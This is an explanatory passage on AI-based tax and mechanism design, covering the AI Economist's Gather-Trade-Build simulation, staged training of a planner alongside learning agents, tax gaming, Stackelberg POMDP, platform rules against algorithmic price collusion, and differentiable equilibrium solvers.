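Whether rates should rise or fall with income depends heavily on how many very high incomes there are. For the top bracket, a equals m/(m − z⁺), where z⁺ is the income at which the bracket starts and m is the average income in it. Suppose the bracket starts at 510, G is 0.1 and the elasticity is 0.5. The best rate is 47% if the average income in the bracket is 1,020 (a = 2), but 21% if the average is 600 (a = 6.7).

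Saez's analysis assumes that each person makes a single decision and that one person's response doesn't affect anyone else's income. Economists have also studied taxes over several periods, but Zheng and colleagues note that concrete results exist only for economies with two steps.

### Gather-Trade-Build

Neither assumption holds in Gather-Trade-Build, the simulation that Zheng and colleagues built to test their method. Four or ten simulated workers, called agents, move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and build houses. Building a house uses one unit of each material and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Agents can also offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone at any whole price from 0 to 10 coins, and a sale takes place when two offers match. At each step an agent therefore chooses among 50 actions: 44 offers, four directions to move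 in, building, and doing nothing.

On the main map, Open-Quadrant, water divides the grid into four connected areas. One has wood, one has stone, one has both and one has neither. In Split-World, a barrier confines some of the ten agents to a half that has only stone, so they must buy any wood they need.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner, the simulated government, sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets. The brackets are those of the US federal income tax, with $1,000 counted as one coin, and start at 0, 9.7, 39.5, 84.2, 160.7, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. Each rate is a multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, so the planner can choose among about 1.8 billion schedules. Under the actual US rates, which rise from 10% to 37%, an agent that earned 100 coins in a year would owe about 18.

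At the end of the year the planner collects the tax T and shares the revenue equally. With N agents, agent i's income after tax is

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ − T(zᵢ) + (1/N)·Σⱼ T(zⱼ).

In a four-agent economy, each agent gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so a 40% rate costs it only 30% of an extra coin. In a real country, this refund would be negligible.

As in Mirrlees's problem, the planner can't observe skill. It sees market prices, what each agent owns and what each earned in the previous year.

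Without taxes, the agents learned to specialise. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), describes a typical run in which the four agents could earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The two least skilled agents never built houses and earned money by selling wood and stone, while the most skilled did little except build. Nobody had programmed these roles, but an economist would expect them.

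### What the agents and the planner maximise

An agent's utility depends on the coins C it has accumulated and the total labour L it has spent:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L.

The parameter η makes each additional coin worth less than the last. A second preprint, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), gives its value as 0.23. Moving and gathering each take 0.21 units of labour, trading takes 0.05 and building takes 2.1.

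These numbers show how a tax discourages work. For an agent with 1,000 coins, building a house for 22.2 coins adds about 4.5 to utility. Building one for 11.3 coins adds about 2.3, which barely makes up for the labour of building, without counting the labour of gathering materials. If the skilled agent faces a marginal rate of 75%, it keeps a quarter of the 22.2 coins and later gets back a quarter of the tax. The house then adds only about 2.0 to its utility, so the agent is better off if it stops building.

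The planner maximises one of two measures of social welfare, and Zheng and colleagues trained a separate planner for each. The one they call utilitarian is a weighted average of the agents' utilities:

swf = Σᵢ ωᵢ·uᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ and all the weights adding up to 1.

Here, if the four agents hold 100, 200, 300 and 600 coins, the poorest gets half of the total weight and the richest a twelfth, whereas a standard utilitarian would weight everybody equally.

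The other measure is equality times productivity:

swf = eq(C)·Σᵢ Cᵢ, where eq(C) = 1 − (N/(N − 1))·gini(C) and gini(C) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N·Σᵢ Cᵢ).

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents have the same number of coins and 0 when one agent has them all. In the example, the total is 1,200, the Gini index is 1/3, equality is 0.556 and the measure is 667.

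The product looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out shows that it favours the poor strongly. With four agents ranked from poorest to richest, it equals

2·C₁ + (4/3)·C₂ + (2/3)·C₃ + 0·C₄.

The richest agent's coins add nothing to the measure. If it had 1,000 coins instead of 600, productivity would rise by a third, equality would fall to 0.417 and the measure would still be 667. That agent's work raises the measure only through the tax it pays and the wood and stone it buys from the others. The measure also leaves out labour, so a policy that made the poorest agent work twice as hard for a few more coins would count as an improvement.

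### Why training both at once is unstable

RegretNet's training program can search for each bidder's most profitable lie every time the auction changes. In Gather-Trade-Build, a best response is a plan for 1,000 steps that takes millions of trials to learn, so the planner has to learn from agents that are still learning.

A flat tax shows what can go wrong. Suppose workers earn 100·(1 − τ) in total once they have adjusted to a rate of τ. Revenue is highest at a rate of 50%, when they earn 50 and the government collects 25. If the planner tries 60% before the workers react, it collects 30 and learns that a higher rate raises more revenue. Once the workers adjust, revenue drops to 24. A rate of 70% then looks better, because 70% of 40 is 28. A planner that always learned from workers who hadn't yet adjusted to its latest rate would keep raising the rate until nobody worked.

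The agents have a related difficulty, because the reward for the same work changes whenever the planner changes the rates. At first the agents act almost at random, and most random actions take labour without earning coins. An agent that also pays high taxes loses utility from nearly everything it tries, and soon learns to do nothing. When no agent earns anything, every tax schedule gives the same result, so the planner can't learn either.

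### Training in stages

Zheng and colleagues steadied the process by making it harder in stages.

1. **Work without taxes.** For 50 million steps the agents learn in an economy with no taxes. Labour costs start low and rise gradually, so the agents find out how to earn coins before effort becomes expensive. (A table in the 2021 preprint gives 25 million steps for this stage.)
2. **Low taxes.** The planner may then set rates, but none above 10%. This cap rises to 100% over the next 27 million steps.
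3. **Random taxes.** In the same period, the program forces the planner to choose rates almost at random. It does so by adding a bonus for entropy to the planner's objective. Entropy is the average of −log π, where π is the probability of the chosen action, and it is highest when all choices are equally likely. The bonus shrinks over the first 50 million steps with taxes.
4. **Joint learning.** The planner and the agents continue to learn together. The whole period with taxes lasts a billion steps, or a million runs of ten tax years each.

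The random taxes do the most to solve the problem in the flat-tax example. Each agent observes the current rates before it acts, and after training on many random schedules, the agents' network can respond to a wide range of them. When the planner later tries 60%, the agents react within the same tax year, and the planner collects 24 in revenue instead of 30.

Each actor learns by a policy gradient method. In its basic form, the change in the network's weights θ is proportional to the average of

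(Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ)·∇log π(a | o; θ).

Here o is what the actor observes, a is the action it takes, and rₜ is its reward at step t. The update makes an action more likely if high rewards follow it. An agent's reward is the change in its utility at each step, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. The discount factor γ is 0.998, so a gain at the end of the run counts about 14% as much as one at the start.

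One network controls all the agents, but they behave differently because each feeds its own skill, belongings and surroundings into it. In each round of training, the program updates this network 40 times and the planner's network four times, in smaller steps. The planner's slower learning probably also helps the agents keep up with it.

Even with all these measures, social welfare swung widely early in training. It fell while taxes were being introduced and began to rise after about 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the planner's randomness too quickly, the planner did not improve. They stopped training once behaviour looked stable, but nobody can calculate the best responses in an economy this complex. The agents may therefore have missed profitable strategies, just as a search for lies may miss the best one.

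### A check against theory

Zheng and colleagues first tried their method on a problem that theory can solve. One hundred agents each choose once how many hours l to work, at an hourly wage ν between 1.24 and 159. An agent's utility is its income after tax minus 0.0005·l^3.5, so under a marginal rate τ it works

l = ((1 − τ)·ν / 0.00175)^0.4 hours.

An agent with a wage of 20 works 42 hours without tax and about 36 hours when taxed at 30%. The exponent 0.4 is also the elasticity of income. It is the same for every agent, and no agent's choice depends on what the others do, so both of Saez's assumptions hold.

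The trained planner set almost the same rates as Saez's formula. Over five training runs, welfare under the two showed no statistically significant difference, and it was much lower with no taxes or with the US rates. This is good evidence that the training can find the best tax schedule when agents make one independent choice, but it doesn't show that the training can also do so when they make a thousand connected choices.

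### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

In the full simulation, Zheng and colleagues compared the trained planner against no taxes, the US rates and a version of Saez's formula. In every case the agents learned to respond to the tax they faced. The table gives the planner's gains over Saez's formula in Open-Quadrant, averaged over ten training runs.

| Agents | Utilitarian welfare | Equality times productivity |
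|---|---|---|
| 4 | +8% | +12% |
| 10 | +2% | +8.6% |

The 12% gain is equivalent to giving each agent 12% more coins at the same level of inequality, because doubling everyone's coins doubles the measure. The 8% gain is harder to interpret, because adding a constant to every agent's utility would change the percentage without changing anyone's behaviour.

The trained planner also had the highest average welfare on both measures in all four versions of Split-World. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the US tax rates on equality times productivity when the two middle-skilled agents had access to wood.

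The US rates often beat Saez's formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. In those cases, the trained planner beat the best alternative by less than it beat Saez's formula. This is also a reason for caution about using the formula as a benchmark, since nobody designed the US rates for this economy.

Part of the gain came from trade. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose in the four-agent economy, the two least skilled agents earned less, although they never earned enough to pay that rate. The most skilled agent built less and bought less wood and stone, so prices and sales fell. Saez's formula leaves this effect out. The trained planner kept the rate on those incomes low, and the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trade. The most skilled agent also transferred 46% more to the others through taxes.

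### The schedules it learned

The US rates rise with income. The rates from Saez's formula mostly fall, because the simulation caps skill and so has few very high incomes, the same effect as in the top-bracket example. The trained planner's rates followed neither pattern. In the four-agent economy, they were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under the planner's rates, at least 64% more incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins than under the other systems, and 92% fewer were above 510.

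Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. The reasoning behind Saez's formula suggests a partial explanation. A 40% rate on income between 39 and 160 coins takes 48.5 coins from an agent that earns 300, but doesn't affect whether that agent builds another house. The rate does discourage agents whose income ends within that range, and how much that matters depends on how many there are and what they would otherwise have produced. Zheng and colleagues named a schedule of this shape "Camelback" and also tried it on human players.

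Training runs in the same economy with the same welfare measure produced similar tax schedules. The typical distance between two of these schedules was 0.15, equivalent to a difference of about 6 percentage points in each of the seven tax rates. Between schedules from different economies or welfare measures, it was 0.57, or about 22 points per rate. The schedules were therefore not due to chance in a single run, though repeated runs could also agree on a schedule that isn't the best.

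The tax schedule the planner learns can reverse from one economy to another. In Split-World, when the aim was equality times productivity and the two most skilled agents had access to wood, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84 coins. When those agents had no access to wood, it taxed the higher incomes at higher rates. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts to its surroundings. It also means that a planner trained on the wrong map could get the direction of the schedule wrong.

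### How fair the contest with Saez was

To use Saez's formula, Zheng and colleagues needed a value for the elasticity. The usual way to estimate one is to compare incomes under different tax rates. They ran the four-agent economy under a range of flat taxes and fitted the line

log Z = e·log(1 − τ) + constant,

where Z is the agents' total income. The slope was 0.87. They then tried many other values in the formula, retrained the agents under each and measured the resulting welfare. The best value was about 3, and they used the best value for each economy and each welfare measure in the final comparison.

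An elasticity of 3 overstates how strongly these agents respond to taxes. It implies that a flat tax of 20% would halve total income, while the measured elasticity of 0.87 implies a fall of 18%. In effect, raising the elasticity to 3 was a way to lower all the tax rates at once. With G at 0.5 and a at 2, for example, it lowers the formula's rate from 22% to 8%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to interactions between agents. Interactions probably matter, but a regression on total income already includes their overall effect when all rates rise together. It misses how the rate in one bracket affects incomes in another. The mismatch for equality times productivity probably has another cause too. Saez's formula treats free time as compensation for the income people lose by working less, while this measure counts only the lost coins, so the best rates for it should be lower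 than the formula gives. That can't be the whole explanation, since a value of about 3 was also best for the utilitarian measure, which does count labour.

Tuning the elasticity was generous to Saez, because a real government can't run its economy many times and keep the best result. In other respects the trained planner had the advantage:

- It could adjust seven rates separately, while the tuning of Saez's formula adjusted one number.
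- It could change the rates each year in response to prices and to what each agent owned and had earned. The formula used the distribution of incomes over many past runs.
- It trained directly on the measure that decided the contest. Zheng and colleagues gave Saez's formula welfare weights proportional to 1/z for both measures, and they acknowledged in the 2020 preprint that these don't match either one exactly.

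A direct search for the best seven fixed rates would have provided a stronger baseline and shown how much of the 12% came from a better schedule and how much from changing the rates every year. In the first preprint, Zheng and colleagues did try a simpler planner, whose rates were a linear function of what it observed, but left it out of their charts because it did much worse than the US rates and Saez's formula. The results therefore show that the trained planner beat one application of Saez's formula in an economy that breaks the formula's assumptions, but not how it compares with the best an economist could do there.

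### From 16% to 12%

The 2020 preprint reported a 16% gain over Saez's formula in equality times productivity, compared with 12% in the later versions. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so their product rose by about 31%. The later versions don't explain the drop from 16% to 12%, but several parts of the experiment had changed.

| | 2020 preprint | 2022 article |
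|---|---|---|
| Gain over Saez's formula | 16% | 12% |
| Elasticity in the formula | Estimated by regression | Chosen for the highest welfare |
| Training with taxes | 400 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| Agents' starting places | Random | Fixed according to skill |
| Planner sees the map | Yes | No |

The change in the elasticity is the most likely reason. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues re-estimated it at the start of each tax year from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates. Their later tests showed that estimating it this way produces much lower welfare than using the best value, so the first comparison was with a weaker version of the formula. The effect of the other changes is unknown. Longer training, for example, should have helped the planner, but it also gave the agents more time to find ways to avoid the tax. The 12% figure is the better one to cite because it comes from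 the harder comparison.

### How the agents learned to avoid tax

Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can't hide income, but they can choose which year they earn it in. Suppose the first 50 coins of a year's income are taxed at 40% and the rest at 10%. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 each year, or 40 in total. If it earns 100 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 20 + 5 = 25, which saves it 15. If four agents share the tax revenue equally, it gets 3.75 coins less back, so it ends up 11.25 coins better off.

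The saving exists because the marginal rate falls as income rises. If the two rates were swapped, earning 50 twice would incur 10 in tax and earning 100 once would incur 25, so a steady income would be taxed less. Accordingly, high-earning agents learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years under Saez's rates and the trained planner's, but not under the US rates, which rise throughout.

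Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, to distinguish it from evasion. The simulation's rules make it easy. The planner counts the change in an agent's coins over the year as income, so an agent can lower its taxable income one year by buying wood and stone, then build with them the next. The simulation penalises labour by the same amount whether an agent spreads it evenly or does it all at once, and agents never have to spend coins to live. Real workers have rent to pay and tire after long hours, so most would find it harder to earn everything in alternate years, though a business owner who can delay an invoice might do something similar.

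The trained planner lost more revenue when gaming increased, but it still collected more than the other systems did. Its welfare figures already include these losses, because it learned its rates while the agents were learning to avoid tax. Reserve prices fitted to past bids, by contrast, do not account for how bidders will adapt to them. The planner's rates account only for the tricks that the agents discovered, however. Taxing each agent's average income over the ten years would eliminate gaming across years, but Zheng and colleagues let the planner choose only the rates for one year at a time.

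## Other ways to compute how participants will respond

The AI Economist's welfare figures are meaningful only if the simulated workers have found their best response to the tax. If they could still gain by working less or by moving income to another year, the planner's score is based on behavior that would change once they noticed. The results of testing any policy in simulation depend on this condition. Even when it holds, a policy may have no single predicted result, because there can be more than one set of choices in which everyone is responding best to everyone else.

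### One tax, two outcomes

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only her own strategy. Suppose a woodcutter and a carpenter each decide whether to work or stay idle. Working takes effort that each values at 4. If both work, they build a house and each earns 10 before tax. If only one works, there is no house and she earns nothing. With a 50% income tax, they gain the following amounts, with the woodcutter's listed first.

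| | Carpenter works | Carpenter stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Woodcutter works | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| Woodcutter stays idle | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both work, neither wants to stop, because she would lose 1. If both are idle, neither wants to start, because she would lose 4 by working alone. Both situations are therefore equilibria. The government collects 10 if they work and nothing if they don't. With a tax of 10%, each gains 5 when both work, and the same two equilibria exist, with revenue of 2 or nothing. (Each tax also has an unstable equilibrium in which both choose at random.)

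When a planner compares the two taxes by simulation, the result depends on how the simulated people learn. If they start out working, they keep working under either tax, and the 50% rate raises more revenue. If each instead starts by working at random half of the time, the average payoff from working under the 50% tax is 0.5·1 − 0.5·4 = −1.5, so both learn to stay idle. Under the 10% tax it is 0.5·5 − 0.5·4 = 0.5, so both learn to work, and the lower rate raises more. Economists call the problem of predicting which equilibrium will occur "equilibrium selection."

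### Training a whole economy at once

Zheng and colleagues trained their planner and workers together, in stages that kept learning stable. Joint training needs only a simulation and a reward for each participant, but it is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, let alone a particular one. Curry, Trott and colleagues applied joint training to an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

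Each step of the simulation by Curry and colleagues is a quarter of a year. A consumer chooses a firm to work for, how many hours to work and how much of each firm's product to buy. A firm sets its price and its wage. The government sets one tax rate on wages and one on profits, and shares the revenue equally among consumers. The simulation omits economists' usual assumption that prices adjust until supply equals demand, so a firm that runs short of goods rations them.

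The consumers learn first, while wages and prices stay fixed. The program then gradually widens the range of wages and prices that firms may set, so that consumers experience many combinations before the firms begin to learn. It introduces taxes in the same way. Without these stages, training ended much more often in an economy that produced almost nothing.

Without foreign trade, most runs stagnated even with training in stages. Wages were very low, so people hardly worked and firms had little to sell. Tax rates made no visible difference because there was almost nothing to tax. One run reached much higher employment, consumption and welfare, so the rules of the economy did not make stagnation inevitable. When Curry and colleagues added an export market that would buy a limited amount from each firm at any price, firms always had some reason to produce, and training produced a range of working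 economies.

The researchers tested whether a result was an equilibrium by holding the strategies of two of the three groups fixed and training the third for longer. Over ten runs, the extra training added less than 3% to what consumers had gained in the original training, less than 10% for firms and less than 1% for the government. Without a few anomalies, the figures were below 0.2%, 5% and 0.1% respectively. The possible gains could be larger than those measured, because further training may miss a better strategy, just as a search for profitable lies in an auction can miss a better lie.

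The test also retrains all the consumers, or all the firms, together, so it doesn't measure what any single one could gain by acting alone. Suppose two firms without costs each charge 10 and split 100 customers, earning 500 each. If one cut its price to 9 and won every customer, it would earn 900. If both cut to 9, each would earn 450. A test based on their average profit after retraining both would show no gain, although either firm alone could raise its profit by 80%, so a cartel could pass as an equilibrium. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that a group's best response may not be the best response for each member, and explain that testing so many agents separately was impractical.

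The spread of outcomes also makes the government's contribution hard to measure. Under the trained government, social welfare in the open economy ranged from about 3,000 to 4,000, depending on the solution that training reached. The best fixed tax rate gave 3,160. The paper reports an improvement of almost 15% for the best solution, but a welfare of 4,000 would be an improvement of 27%, and 3,000 is worse than the fixed rate. Some of the spread may come from differences between the settings, such as the size of the export market, since three repeated runs of one setting gave similar results. Even so, comparing the trained government with a fixed tax says little about the government's contribution unless both face the same equilibrium.

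### Ten thousand households

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a simulator for up to 10,000 households and fitted it to real data. Its households choose how much to work and save, while their earning power changes at random and occasionally jumps to "super-star" level. The government can tax income, wealth and consumption. It doesn't set a rate for each bracket, as the AI Economist does, but uses a formula with two parameters. For income i the tax is

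T(i) = i − (1 − τ)·i^(1−ξ)/(1 − ξ),

which makes the marginal rate 1 − (1 − τ)·i^(−ξ). With τ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.1, a household pays 20% on the last unit of income if its income is 1, and 36% if its income is 10. A higher ξ makes the rates rise faster.

The government sees only the wage and the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest tenth and the poorest half, which keeps the problem manageable at this size. Mi and colleagues compared seven reinforcement learning methods with two traditional economic methods and reported that the learning methods did better. Their simulated households also learned to avoid tax.

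TaxAI assumes that supply always equals demand and calculates the wage as (1 − α)·(K/L)^α, where K is capital, L is total labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. If hardly anybody works, L is close to zero and the wage becomes very high, which draws people back to work. However many households there are, the formula therefore rules out the kind of stagnation that Curry and colleagues found.

### Letting participants learn before scoring the rule

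As the flat-tax example showed, a planner that learns alongside its participants can treat a temporary gain as a lasting one. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; extended October 2026) avoids this by making the participants' learning part of the planner's problem.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. Here she is the leader, who commits to a rule, and the participants are her followers. Each training episode has two phases:

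1. **Response.** The followers start afresh and learn how to act under the leader's current rule. She applies the rule whenever they test it, but receives no reward.
2. **Reward.** The followers stop learning. The leader plays the game once against the strategies they have reached, and her reward is the result.

The leader must use the same rule in both phases. Otherwise a government could charge low taxes while workers learned and high taxes afterwards, and its score would depend on a trick that works only once. Training must also credit the leader's actions in the response phase for the final reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an update based only on the reward phase can move the rule in the wrong direction on average, as the flat tax illustrates.

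The designer has to supply a simulation and a procedure that describes how followers learn. Any procedure works if it tries out the leader's rule and ends with a strategy, which need not be an equilibrium. A theorem guarantees that the best rule in the combined problem is also the best one to commit to against followers who learn by that procedure. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this rule, or that real people or programs learn in the same way.

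Gerstgrasser and colleagues first applied the method to a small auction for one item. The first buyer values it at 0.2 80% of the time and at 1 otherwise, while the second values it at 0.4 half the time and at 0 otherwise. The seller wants the item to go to whoever values it most, but can only make each buyer one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best order and prices yield an average value of 0.38. If each buyer can first send one of two messages, the best rule yields 0.44, as much as if the seller knew the buyers' values. However, buyers may send misleading messages.

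In the response phase, each simulated buyer shifts towards messages that have earned it high payoffs, until no buyer could gain more than 0.05 by always sending a different message. All 25 training runs reached 0.44. With three to six possible values per buyer, the best rules found in each run averaged between 0.03 and 0.06 above the optimum without messages. The 0.05 tolerance is large relative to these improvements.

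Retraining the followers for every candidate rule takes a lot of computation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also trained a follower in advance on many different rules. When it meets a new rule, it receives the actions the leader would take in a few situations and uses them to choose its strategy. They tested this on a version of the arcade game *Space Invaders* in which a seller and a buyer trade scarce ammunition. The average price was 0.66 when the seller committed first to her prices and 0.24 when the buyer committed first to what he would pay. So far the method works only for one follower, because several followers would also have to respond to one another.

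### A platform whose sellers learn to keep prices high

On a shopping site, the followers may actually be learning programs. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that sellers using Q-learning can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, asked whether the site could prevent this through its "buy box", the part of the page that determines which offers a customer sees.

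Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, repeatedly choose among five prices between 0.95 and 2.10. Customers buy one of the displayed products or nothing, and they benefit from seeing both because they like variety. If prices could take any value, each seller would charge about 1.47 in one round of ordinary competition, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Consumer surplus, the benefit to customers beyond what they pay, would be 0.72 under competition and 0.33 under single ownership.

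Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest had proposed showing only the cheaper seller, or choosing which seller to show based partly on past prices. Both rules helped customers, but showing one seller instead of two reduces surplus, from 0.94 to 0.77 at a price of 1.24. Brero and colleagues' platform instead sets a price ceiling and shows every seller who meets it. The ceiling is fixed in one version and depends on the prices sellers quote in another.

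The sellers play 50,000 rounds under each candidate rule, and the platform then receives the consumer surplus from 30 further rounds. By the end of training, both sellers charged about 1.24, the lowest available price above their cost, and the platform showed both. Consumer surplus was close to 0.94, the highest possible on this grid of prices if sellers cover their costs. When the platform and the sellers learned at the same time instead, the rules did no better than the stronger of the two hand-written ones. The experiment compares the two ways of training directly, but only in one small market, and the joint version as described had none of the AI Economist's stages.

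The learned rule excludes any seller who charges more than the ceiling, so she sells nothing. If the ceiling is only slightly above cost, a seller charging less always gains by raising her price to the ceiling, so both sellers charge exactly that amount. This price can be lower than the price under ordinary competition, but the platform has to know roughly what the goods cost the sellers. When Brero and colleagues raised that cost to 1.38 or 1.67, the fixed ceiling left customers with no surplus because no seller could meet it without a loss.

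A ceiling that responds to quoted prices can adapt to higher costs. Brero and colleagues trained one with random prices in 40% of the scored rounds, so that training covered prices the sellers would not normally choose. It then allowed more of the expensive offers to be shown when costs were high, and still held prices down at the original cost.

The researchers also shortened the sellers' learning to save computing time. After 50,000 rounds, the sellers would still have picked a random price about 60% of the time, so the program switched off this experimentation while it scored the platform. The platform therefore trained against sellers at an early stage of learning, and more experienced sellers might respond differently.

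### A single equilibrium that learners miss

The 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* returns to this market with 15 possible prices and a cost that the platform can't see, which is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.5. The same rule has to work for both costs. The table gives average consumer surplus against newly trained sellers.

| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed ceiling, 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
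| Simple hand-set rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The paper's summary reports that the learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4%. But their mean score is lower than the hand-set rule's, because five of the 25 training runs scored 0.58 or less. A platform that could test the rules on simulated sellers would discard those five, though the simulated sellers would need to resemble the real ones.

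The hand-set rule shows both sellers if neither charges more than 1.31. If either charges more, it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they tie, and it never shows a price above 1.55. If the cost is 1.0 and both charge 1.31, each earns 0.152 per round. A seller who cut her price one step to 1.24 would sell more but earn only 0.133, and one who raised it would not be shown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked every pair of prices and found that both sellers charging 1.31 is the only single-round equilibrium in which sellers don't randomise.

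Yet the learning sellers reached it in only 20 of 25 trials, and settled at 1.47 or 1.55 in the other five. One of the best learned rules led them to 1.31 in all 25 trials. The two rules differ only in some cases where sellers' prices are unequal. Those cases affect what sellers earn while they experiment, and therefore which prices they settle on. Removing every equilibrium but one is therefore not enough to predict what learning programs will do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the learned rule would keep its advantage if sellers used a different learning program.

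### Differentiating through an equilibrium solver

Another approach skips the learning and calculates an equilibrium directly. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a network to choose the rule by calculating how a small change in the rule would move the equilibrium. This is difficult with ordinary equilibria because a game may have several separate ones, and a small change in the rule can make one disappear.

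They therefore use correlated equilibria. Imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only her own part. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. With σ(a) as the probability of combination a and Gₚ(a) as player p's payoff, the condition is

Σ σ(a″, a₋ₚ)·[Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a″, a₋ₚ)] ≤ ε, summed over the others' actions a₋ₚ,

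for every recommended action a″ and every alternative a′. Thoma and colleagues allow a small gain of ε = 0.01. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to obey before she hears her recommendation, which makes the condition easier to meet. No coordinator need exist, because the shared history of a repeated game can play the same part.

Any mixture of two such equilibria is another one, so the set has no gaps, and exactly one member has the highest entropy. This is the most evenly spread lottery that players would still obey. Choosing it gives every game a single prediction, and with ε above zero that prediction has a derivative almost everywhere. The training then runs as follows:

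1. A network called the generator reads a description of the situation and sets payments or taxes, which fix the players' payoffs.
2. A second network, trained beforehand to solve games, predicts the highest-entropy equilibrium.
3. The program scores the result and passes the derivatives back through the solver to improve the generator. The solver itself doesn't change.

The designer must be able to write the situation as a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. The method guarantees a unique answer if the solver is exact, but the solver is only an approximation. The generator may also converge to a poor rule.

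Thoma and colleagues tested three tasks on games with 2 to 16 actions per player. In the contract task, an employer pays workers according to the outcome because she can't see what each of them did. The outcomes are worth between −5 and 5 to her. In the scheduling task, players choose machines for their jobs, and a designer taxes their choices so that the last machine finishes sooner. In the third task, the generator must produce a game whose equilibrium matches a given target. The distance from the target would be 0.400 if all combinations of actions were equally likely. The table compares the trained solver's predictions with the results of a conventional solver, which are exact up to a small tolerance.

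| Task | Equilibrium | Trained solver | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Matching: distance from target | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The exact results are worse in every row. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to exploit the solver's errors, much as an auction network can profit from lies that its search misses. With correlated equilibria and the exact solver, 48% of the contracts left the employer worse off than no contract. A local search starting from the generator's contracts found better ones nearby, raising the employer's gain from 0.05 to 0.29, and from 0.20 to 0.52 in the coarse version. Thoma and colleagues suggest continuing to train the solver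 on the games the generator produces, so that its errors are harder to exploit.

The size of the game is another obstacle, because computation grows with the number of combinations of players' actions. Two players with 16 actions each have 256 combinations. The AI Economist has four workers with 50 actions each, which makes 6.25 million combinations for a single step, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. Thoma and colleagues hope that more compact descriptions of games will help.

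They defend the highest-entropy choice as cautious, because it never gives the employer's most optimistic result. But it can rank rules badly. Under the 50% tax, the woodcutter and the carpenter both work 47% of the time in the highest-entropy equilibrium, for an average revenue of 4.7. Under the 10% tax, they both work only 25% of the time, and revenue is 0.5. The higher tax appears to make people work more because the woodcutter only obeys an instruction to work if the carpenter is likely enough to be working too, and a higher tax raises the likelihood he requires. A designer relying on this prediction would choose the 50% tax. Two people who began by working at random half of the time would then learn to stay idle, and the government would collect nothing.

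## Overfitting to simulated behaviour

Suppose people report an income of (1 − t)^e, where t is a flat tax rate and e is the elasticity of income. Revenue is then t·(1 − t)^e, which is highest when t = 1/(1 + e). A planner trained to maximize revenue from simulated taxpayers with an elasticity of 0.25 sets a rate of 80%, which raises 0.535 in the simulation. If real people have an elasticity of 1, that rate raises only 0.16, while a rate of 50% would raise 0.25. More training in the same simulation can't fix this, because 80% already maximizes revenue from the simulated taxpayers.

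The opposite mistake, overestimating the elasticity, loses less revenue. A planner trained on people with an elasticity of 1 sets a tax rate of 50%. If the real elasticity is 0.25, the government collects 0.42 instead of 0.535, a loss of 21%, compared with 36% in the first case.

### The Lucas critique

An elasticity estimated from past data can mislead. People's decisions depend on the policy they face and on the policy they expect, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976.

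Suppose the tax rate has been 20% for years and the government raises it to 30% for one year. With an elasticity of 0.25, people earn about 3% less. But they also know that the rate will fall again, so they delay a tenth of their remaining income until the next year. Reported income drops by 13%, and the government calculates an elasticity of about 1. Based on that estimate, it would set a permanent rate of about 50%, but the best rate is 80%, because nobody can escape a permanent tax by waiting a year.

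The first advantage that Zheng and colleagues list for the AI Economist in their 2022 article is that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its simulated workers adapt along with the policy. This is partly right, since the planner can try a new tax schedule and let the workers respond, rather than extrapolate from how they behaved under an earlier one. For example, the workers alternated between high-income and low-income years, which no record of their behaviour without taxes would have revealed.

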